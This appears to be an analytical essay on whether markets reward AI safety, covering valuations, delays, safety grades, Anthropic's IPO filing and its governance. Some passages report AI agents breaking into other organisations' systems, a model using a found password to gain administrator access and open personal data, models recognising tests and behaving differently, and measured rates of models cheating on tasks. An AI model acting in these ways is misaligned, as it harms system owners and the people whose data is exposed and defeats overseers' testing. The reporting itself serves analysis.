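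Even a completed funding round would be only a rough measure of how investors reacted to a delay. In September, OpenAI's estimate of its value was $300 billion higher than what investors had offered. A delay that reduced the company's value by 4% would lower the price by about $50 billion, a sixth of that gap. Private investors can also ask for better terms instead of a lower price, such as the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company fails. The published valuation would then stay the same even though investors had become more worried.

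Anthropic's valuation as a private company is similarly hard to interpret. In April it withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A month later, investors valued the company at $965 billion. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. Investors may have approved of the restraint, but withholding a model because it is too powerful also advertises how powerful the company's models are, so investors may have been rewarding capability alone.

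### Meta's delay

Meta's shares have traded for years, so analysts know how they normally behave. In mid-September, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had already made the decision by then, and he mentioned the delay during a wider argument about whether the industry needed to slow down. Any share-price reaction to his remarks would therefore reflect both the delay and his views on the industry.

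Meta's shares rose 11.4% on 21 September, after the launch of its Muse assistant, but that rise does not measure the cost of the delay either. Investors may have been relieved that the product had arrived, or they may have liked the product itself. Any effect of a delay would also be small compared with Meta's advertising business. If AI models made up a tenth of Meta's value and a delay reduced that part by 4%, the shares would fall by 0.4%, less than many ordinary daily moves.

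### Companies choose when to delay

Developers choose when to delay a model, and they are more likely to do so when they have little to lose. The delays that investors can react to are therefore not typical of those that safety might require.

Suppose a six-week delay costs a company between 0% and 10% of its value, depending on the circumstances, with every amount in that range equally likely. A company willing to lose at most 2% for safety will delay only when the cost is no more than that. An analyst who studies its delays will find an average cost of 1%, although the average across all circumstances is 5%. The 1% figure would be correct for the delays that happened but would greatly understate the cost of a delay that a regulator imposed at a bad time.

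The circumstances of the 2026 delays partly fit this pattern. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's new models were three weeks old when Amodei published his essay, and the company had just raised more than $80 billion. But Anthropic was under pressure from competitors. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites data from the payments company Ramp in which GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of businesses' AI spending and Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models, for 8%. Google had also released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, so the delay probably cost it something.

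Selection can also make delays look more expensive than they are, because a developer may have to delay after its tests find a serious fault. Investors then learn about the fault and the delay together, and a fall in the share price could be a response to either. If OpenAI had been listed, the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra could have caused such a fall, because it revealed that the model had behaved in unauthorized ways. Anthropic said no such fault had caused its own delay, but that removes this problem only if investors believed it.

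Companies also choose the day of the announcement, and a chief executive who expects a bad reaction can wait for a day with good news. Amodei's essay came out on the same day as Anthropic's encryption papers, though there is no evidence that the company planned this to support the share price. Whether or not the timing was planned, an analyst cannot easily separate investors' reaction to the essay from their reaction to the papers.

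### A better test

The best test would use delays whose timing the developer did not choose. A government could select some new models at random for an extra month of testing and announce each choice after the market had closed. On average, the selected models would be no more dangerous than the others, and their developers would be no better able to wait. The difference between the share prices of the two groups would measure the cost of a delay by one company alone.

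A law could provide something close to this without a lottery. Amodei wants the waiting period of 60 to 90 days to apply to models significantly more powerful than earlier ones. If the law set a precise threshold, an analyst could compare developers whose models were just above it with those just below. Their models would be almost equally capable, but only the first group would have to wait. The comparison would fail if developers adjusted their models to stay under the threshold.

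An analyst would also need more cases. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 5% a day, and a detectable loss must be at least twice its standard error, seven unrelated delays would be enough to detect an average loss of 4%. Detecting an average loss of 1% would take 100 delays. Using prices from the minutes after each announcement would reduce the number of delays needed, because less unrelated news arrives in ten minutes than in a day. On 30 November, the trades between 9:07 and 9:30, before the market opened, would be more informative than the closing price.

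Rivals' share prices would help distinguish between the explanations. If investors think a delay puts one developer behind, its shares should fall and its rivals' should rise. If they expect a rule that binds everyone, all developers' shares could rise. Good news about the developer's own products should raise its shares and either lower its rivals' or leave them unchanged. Alphabet's gain of more than 7% on 30 November is consistent with investors expecting a common rule, but also with the recovery in AI shares that had begun the week before.

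Anthropic has said that it will postpone pretraining again if it is not satisfied in January. If it announced a longer delay then, with no other news, the market's reaction would be somewhat easier to interpret than the one in November, because the shares will have traded for more than a month and their entry into the MSCI index will be over. However, up to 303 million more shares become available for sale on 15 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie*, and this could disturb the price for a while. The delay would also still be one that Anthropic had chosen.

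## What company valuations have tracked: revenue, model quality and safety records

A share price on any one day reflects investors' opinion of caution along with all the other news. Valuations over two years may be more informative, because lasting differences between developers have time to affect them. Since early 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations have broadly followed their revenue, which has depended partly on which company had the better model. There is no clear sign that either valuation followed the company's safety record.

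### Valuations and revenue since 2025

The table shows each valuation divided by the developer's run rate at about that time. "Company" marks figures the developer published, "press" marks news reports, and "source" marks figures the press attributed to unnamed people.

| Date | Developer | Valuation | Run rate | Ratio | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion (company) | $1 billion in January (company) | 62 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
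| March 2025 | OpenAI | $300 billion (company) | $10 billion in June (company) | 30 | GPT-4.5 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion (company) | $5 billion (company) | 37 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion (source) | $12 billion in July (company) | 42 | GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion (company) | $14 billion (company) | 27 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion (company) | $24 billion (company) | 36 | GPT-5.4 |
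| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion (press) | $46 billion (calculated) | 21 | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | $1.4 trillion sought (source) | $50 billion in October (source) | 28 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion at the IPO price (press) | $67 billion (calculated) | 22 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 1 December 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion sought (press) | $50 billion in October (source) | 25 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
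| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic | $2.2 trillion (calculated) | $67 billion (calculated) | 33 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The calculated run rates are quarterly revenue times four. According to the blogger Zvi, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. That puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion. BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83* (2026) reports $16.29 billion in revenue for the first half of the year, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

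OpenAI's $50 billion figure is less certain. The Paypers reports that it comes from an unnamed person who told Reuters what the company was telling investors, and that OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its IPO, while its revenue rose about 67-fold. The ratio of valuation to revenue fell because investors in early 2025 were already paying for much of the growth that followed.

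The relative valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic also followed revenue. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was worth 2.7 times as much as Anthropic and had 2.4 times the revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic's valuation at its IPO price was 1.2 times the valuation OpenAI was seeking, and its revenue was 1.3 times OpenAI's.

If investors paid extra for Anthropic's reputation for caution, its valuation should have been higher relative to its revenue than OpenAI's. At the IPO price, the ratio of valuation to annualized revenue was 22 for Anthropic and 25 for OpenAI. But OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, which would lower its ratio to 18. Two weeks after the IPO, Anthropic's ratio was 33. These ratios are too unstable to establish that investors paid a premium for either company.

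Model quality seems to affect valuations mainly through sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 146% in the second quarter and by 45% in the third. Zvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of three successive Claude Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra came out. By the time of the IPO, the two companies' best models were close. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another.

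### How investors priced Anthropic's listing

In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. Later that month the company briefed them on its finances, and they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%. The valuations under discussion then fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, and some investors considered $1.1 trillion.

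The midpoint of the estimates fell by about 28% after the briefing and by another 14% after the market's fall. The first figure is probably too high, because $2 trillion was the top of the early estimates. The second is the drop one would expect in a share that moves about twice as much as the index.

The Paypers lists no safety news among the causes. But Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the training delay in late October, so investors learned about the finances and the delay in the same month. The delay is unlikely to explain much of the fall, since six weeks would plausibly cost 1% to 4% of the company's value. Slower growth is a better explanation. Revenue growing 45% a quarter still more than quadruples in a year, but buyers had just seen it more than double in three months.

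Fear of regulation may also have held the price down. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* lists a possible crackdown by the new Congress among investors' worries, along with volatile markets and public hostility to AI. Investors who worry about a crackdown expect caution to cost money, whether a company chooses it or the government requires it.

One analyst, the financial research firm PitchBook (2026), did score something close to safety. Before the prospectus came out, it gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 and said the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The open questions were whether the founders would keep control and whether the trust that helps choose the board would keep its status. The answers affect who could insist on caution, but PitchBook was assessing their effect on the IPO's price.

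Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, a price range that BusinessToday says valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion with all shares counted. It then sold 980 million at $83. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sale and another 4.9 billion in options, unvested awards and shares reserved for future grants. At $83, the company is worth $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares and $1.5 trillion counting all 18.1 billion.

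The gain since the last private round therefore depends on how it is measured. Investors in May paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, so the share price had risen 41%. Comparing May's $965 billion valuation with the two totals gives a rise of 14% or 55%. The share price is the best guide because it doesn't depend on how many shares an analyst counts. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* values the company at $900 billion in May, probably because it leaves out the money raised in that round.

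On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed at about $97. The fall from the day's high removed about $320 billion from the fully diluted value. Reuters attributed the fall to investors taking early profits. A swing of that size within hours could obscure almost any effect of investors' views about safety on the share price.

Index funds buy the shares in their index without judging each company, and Khaleej Times cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that they would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. An analyst at the research firm IPOX thought some investors simply didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

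### Safety grades beside valuations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Scores use the American grading scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

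| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | $1.5 trillion at the IPO price |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | $1.25 trillion sought |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Part of Alphabet |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Mostly an advertising business |
| Z.AI | D | D− | 0.88 | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | Part of Alibaba |
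| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Part of SpaceX, $1.77 trillion at its IPO |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Private |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Private |

Changes in safety grades and valuations over time don't support the idea that investors reward safety, even though Anthropic has both a higher grade and a higher valuation than OpenAI. Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ while its valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's grade fell, and its valuation still rose from $500 billion to $852 billion. Anthropic's valuation grew faster, but its revenue grew about ninefold between those rounds while OpenAI's doubled. xAI's grade fell to an F a few weeks after SpaceX's record IPO, although SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

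The grades are a rough measure of safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades leave out the break-ins by AI agents and all the delays of the second half of 2026. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, which favours companies that publish a lot. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the index does not suit developers of open models.

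The overall grade is also a weak guide to how well a company protects against catastrophe. In the existential safety category, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The reviewers criticised all three, and Meta, for weakening or dropping their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Investors who wanted to reward protection against catastrophe would have found little difference between these companies.

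Tests of the models themselves produce another ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of tasks designed to tempt it, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. An investor could rank any of the three companies first or second, depending on the test.

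Even the developers may not know how careful their rivals are. On the day Anthropic priced its IPO, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he doubted that either company fully understood the other's safety practices, TheWrap reports. Investors know less than he does, and they cannot factor safety differences they don't know about into a company's valuation.

### Why so few companies cannot separate safety from quality

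Suppose that investors pay

value per dollar of revenue = a + b × model quality + c × safety,

where b and c show how much they care about each. Take two invented developers, one worth 30 times its revenue and the other 24 times. The first has a model that scores 3 points higher and a safety grade that is 0.4 points higher. The difference of 6 fits b = 2 and c = 0, meaning that investors care only about quality. It fits b = 0 and c = 15 equally well, meaning that they care only about safety. Many mixtures fit too, and no amount of precision in the measurements would help to choose between them.

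Developers with the best models also tend to have the best safety grades, which limits how much adding more developers would help. Successful companies can afford larger safety teams, and training a model to follow instructions improves both the product and its safety. If quality and safety have a correlation of ρ, the margin of error for c grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 2.3, so an analyst would need more than five times as many companies to get the same precision as if the two were unrelated. The index covers only nine, and four of them (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI) are part of companies whose valuations also reflect large businesses other than AI models.

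A cleaner comparison would hold the model constant and change only the safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come close, since Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes them as the same model with different levels of protection. But Anthropic sells Mythos, the less restricted version, only to approved customers, so sales figures would not show which version other customers would choose.

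### Whether customers pay for safety

Safety could still raise a valuation indirectly, by bringing in customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that safety work helps sales because businesses want models they can control. He has an interest in investors believing this, but Tsoy's model is a reason to take his argument seriously. In it, businesses pay for AI that makes fewer costly mistakes.

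Anthropic's growth is consistent with the argument. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Customers from the year before spent roughly nine times as much on average. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on businesses. But businesses also buy models because they write good code, and none of these figures shows how much of the spending was for safety. A survey of buyers would not settle this either, since few would say that safety doesn't matter to them.

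Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though access to its strongest model was restricted. From early April the company let only a few trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, and from 12 to 30 June the US government also barred it from releasing Mythos to foreigners.

This shows that a developer can hold back its best model and still grow quickly, but not that customers rewarded the restraint. They were buying Anthropic's other models, and revenue might have grown faster still with Mythos on general sale. The restriction probably cost Anthropic little because it was short of computing power. Withholding one model loses few sales if customers for the other models would use every available chip, but a developer with idle chips would lose more.

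OpenAI's experience suggests that customers do not heavily punish harm to outsiders. In July it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by October it was telling investors that growth had accelerated. Some customers may have left, but a better model seems to have brought in more than enough business to replace them. According to The Paypers, OpenAI had also cut the price of its cheaper models and said that usage rose as a result.

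### A safeguard that customers resisted

The clearest evidence of a commercial cost comes from a rule about customers' data. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep everything businesses typed into its Fable and Mythos models, along with the models' answers, for 30 days. It wanted to search these records for new kinds of cyberattack, because an attacker can split a task into many requests that each look harmless. Many businesses were used to suppliers that kept none of their data.

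Anthropic warned that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI did not follow, and lets eligible customers use its most advanced models without storing their data.

Customers objected, and on 1 September Anthropic said it would replace the rule. Until the replacement was ready, eligible businesses could use Fable with no retention. Zvi reports that the prospectus discusses the problem, and he counts it among the reasons for the weak third quarter. Neither he nor the company gives a figure for the lost sales. Anthropic also had unpopular models and a strong competitor that quarter, so the rule could account for only a small part of the slowdown.

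Even a small loss of revenue would matter to investors. At the IPO price, a safeguard that permanently drove away 1% of Anthropic's revenue would lower its valuation by about $15 billion if the ratio of value to revenue stayed the same. If the safeguard also prevented $15 billion in losses to people outside the company, that would not offset the drop in valuation unless Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay for those losses.

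Customers accepted the replacement that Anthropic began to introduce on 23 November, which shows that they were not against the protection itself. They seem to have objected to a supplier holding their confidential material. They must still keep the data for 30 days, but can do so on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Metz reports that the customer holds the encryption keys, Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time for signs of an attack, and both sides receive an alert if it finds any. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including banks and law firms.

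### Protection for buyers and protection for outsiders

The claim that "safety sells" is therefore more convincing for some kinds of safety than others. A business benefits directly from a model that does the work instead of faking it, or that ignores hidden instructions to leak the company's files. Gray Swan tests models for cheating and for following malicious instructions, and its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that publishing the results will make developers compete to improve them.

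Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. An ordinary business has little reason to pay for stronger ones, because most of the harm they prevent would fall on others. It may even prefer weaker safeguards if strict ones block legitimate research.

The data rule mainly protected the possible victims of cyberattacks, while the customers gave up some of their privacy. The new system lets customers keep more of their privacy, but it may protect outsiders less. Anthropic cannot read the material behind an alert, and the customer decides how to respond. That works well when a criminal has hijacked an honest company's account, but if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns the attacker too.

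## What companies tell investors and which owners can overrule them

Anthropic discussed the trouble over its data rule in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It published the prospectus on 26 October 2026, on a form called the S-1, and revised it before the shares began trading in November. American law makes a company liable to investors for false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so the document is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than an interview or essay by its chief executive.

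### What Anthropic warned investors about

Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The length is weak evidence of unusual risk, because Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, used 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly publish long lists.

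Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some of its staff share this concern. It also disclosed that four of its models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

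Most reporters called these warnings extreme, but Zvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down. The two views are compatible because reporters compared the filing with other companies' filings, while Zvi compared it with what he believes about the danger. People at Anthropic have given much starker estimates elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%.

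The warnings that reporters quoted contain no such number, although one would matter even to investors who care only about their own money. A 10% chance of ruin over ten years is about 1% a year, which would lower the value of the hypothetical developer described earlier by a tenth.

In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It also said that tests before a release may miss a danger, because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently during it, and because some abilities become apparent only after customers have the model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. None of these statements specifies a level of risk at which Anthropic would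 hold a model back.

**Spending on safety.** Anthropic said in the draft that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, but that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety. Wang and Soni note that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power would be smaller, because the company also uses chips to serve customers.

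Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports that a model with hidden faults could therefore damage the work meant to find them and pass the faults on to its successors. New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to test them properly. Yet Zvi sees automating AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

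Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and strict rules for the whole industry. If the accident happened at another developer, Anthropic's shareholders would then bear a small part of the harm.

In the filing, Anthropic disclosed the training delay, which it had begun without waiting for its rivals. Zvi concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Given the training delay, his conclusion is more convincing for a lasting slowdown than for a short one.

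### Why a warning is not a promise

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires companies to disclose their material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, hold or sell (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). Lawyers call each disclosed risk a risk factor.

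Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. Suppose a company hides a known weakness in its safeguards. An investor buys a share at $83, the weakness causes an accident, and the investor sells at $50. The investor could claim up to $33. If the company had described the weakness clearly, the investor would have a much weaker case.

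Companies therefore have a legal reason to list a danger whether or not they intend to reduce it. They must also keep the warning current, because describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already caused harm can mislead investors. This gave Anthropic a good reason to disclose the break-ins.

But disclosing a risk factor does not oblige a company to act on it. Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards might fall behind its models, and also that its public purpose might reduce its profits. It has therefore warned them that they could lose money whether it hurries or waits. Neither warning gives people outside the company a right to compensation.

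### Harms that companies leave out of their filings

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, then sorted both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident.

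In half of these incidents, the company had not named the type of risk beforehand and did not name it in its next filing. Allmendinger and colleagues call these incidents "missed". In another 44.5%, the company named the risk both before and after. In 5.2%, it named the risk only afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

Filings have improved for some kinds of harm but hardly at all for others.

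| Kind of harm | Missed in earlier years | Missed recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security weaknesses | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that harm groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies that list many risks may match more incidents by luck. To check this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, companies would have named the risk beforehand in 29% of the incidents that harmed society, but they did so in 1%.

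They conclude that filings record the risks to companies rather than the harm to other people. Someone who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or stop using the product, all of which cost the company money. Disinformation harms the public, so it rarely gives one person a claim. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, which fits the same pattern because the victims of a fake advertisement on Facebook bear most of the loss.

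The study does not measure what each incident cost the company. A missed incident may have cost nothing, the company may have failed to disclose the cost, or the incident may have been too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon or Apple. The first explanation agrees with the research on pollution, where a company's value fell by only about the legal penalty.

The true coverage is probably lower than half, because a general sentence about AI errors could count as a match. Language models did most of the sorting, although their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples. The results exclude private companies, so they don't show how OpenAI would describe its risks.

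Anthropic's prospectus is an exception to the pattern because it warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth, a type of risk that other companies missed in 38 of 40 incidents. Such a warning binds nobody, but it could still be useful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk in advance, perhaps because investors had already allowed for it.

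### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Investors who read these warnings and want Anthropic to behave differently have little formal power. NDTV Profit and Zvi describe the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other owners | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company that belongs to seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
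| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | No vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |

Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus had no Class F share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), but the company added it in a later version. The share has no claim on profits. Its weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new Class A shares, so the founders keep 50.1% of these votes however much money the company raises. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the share (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so Amodei cannot control the vote alone. If the founders fail to reach a majority, their share generally follows the split among Class A holders.

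The founders also own ordinary (Class A) shares. Financial Express reports that these give each founder 1.6% of the total vote, which brings the seven founders' combined share to about 61% if they vote together. Each founder owns about 3.2% of Class A, or 240 million shares, so the class contains roughly 7.5 billion. Investors in the IPO paid $81 billion for 980 million shares, which make up about 13% of the class and carry about 6.5% of the general vote.

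Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In late 2023 it chose one of Anthropic's five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or block a release directly. If it considered a new model too dangerous but the company's managers wanted to release it, the trust would have to persuade the directors it had chosen to order a delay, or replace them with others who would. By then the model might already be on sale. Zvi also reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

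Formal power can also fail in practice. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought something similar could happen there.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement allows them to put safety before profit but does not specify how much weight to give each.

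Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The law also protects directors whose decision is informed, free of personal interest and within the bounds of sound judgment. Either delaying a model's release by three months or releasing it immediately could meet that standard.

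Class F has no fixed end date. If fewer than three founders remain eligible for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports. The directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Even a large majority of ordinary shareholders would need more than one election to change the board, and the trust could still choose most of the directors.

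### How control protects both caution and haste

Founder control lets Anthropic hold back a model without fearing that angry shareholders will replace its leaders. The founders would win a vote against every other shareholder, whether the others wanted faster releases or longer testing. As long as the founders stay, investors have to guess what the founders will prefer.

Even with control, the founders have reason to care about the share price. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, so a 9% fall after a delay would cost each of them $1.8 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so each would personally lose about $360 million. The charities would bear the rest, and a founder who cares about them has a reason to avoid the whole loss.

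Other developers' owners have little more influence.

| Developer | Who has the final say | Position of ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors | No public shares yet |
| Alphabet | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 | One vote or none per share, compared with ten for the founders' special shares |
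| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 | One vote per share, compared with ten for his special shares |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, in whom the 2026 IPO concentrated power | Little chance of overruling him |

Meta's history shows how such control can work against caution. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Nobody knows whether the activists' proposals would have prevented the harm, but because of Zuckerberg's votes, other shareholders could not force the company to try them. In October, opponents went to court in Delaware over a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve his control.

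A founder's votes also make safety proposals look less popular with other shareholders than they are. Suppose a founder with 61% of the votes opposes a proposal for longer testing, and 20% of all votes support it. The other shareholders have only 39% of the votes, so slightly more than half of their votes support the proposal.

### What index funds do to shareholder pressure

An active fund manager who dislikes a developer's safety record can sell the shares. If enough managers sell, the share price falls and the developer has to give up more of the company to raise the same money. An index fund has to keep the shares, so it cannot threaten to sell over a poor safety record. It also cannot sell in protest at a delay, which gives a cautious company some protection.

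Index funds can still vote and talk to managers, and in theory they have a better reason than most owners to ask for caution. In the two-developer example, if one company delays, its own value falls by 9% but the combined value of the two rises from 1,000 to 1,010, so a fund with equal stakes in both would gain. If both delayed, the total would rise to 1,020.

This incentive is weaker in practice. Index funds cannot yet buy OpenAI, and they compete on low fees, which leaves little money for studying each company's safety work. They also have few votes at Anthropic. If they bought 30% of the IPO shares, the highest estimate for the end of the year, they would have about 4% of Class A shares and 2% of the general vote.

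Investors who can choose what to buy may pay less for a company with a public purpose. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's legal duty to consider humanity could lead some of them to discount its shares. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI cannot reveal such a discount, because both are public benefit corporations.

### Pressure from contracts

Suppliers and lenders can press a developer to hurry even if they have no votes. By Zvi's count, Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. About $450 billion of this is for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks, whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell. Mills notes that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and endanger Anthropic's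 access to computing power.

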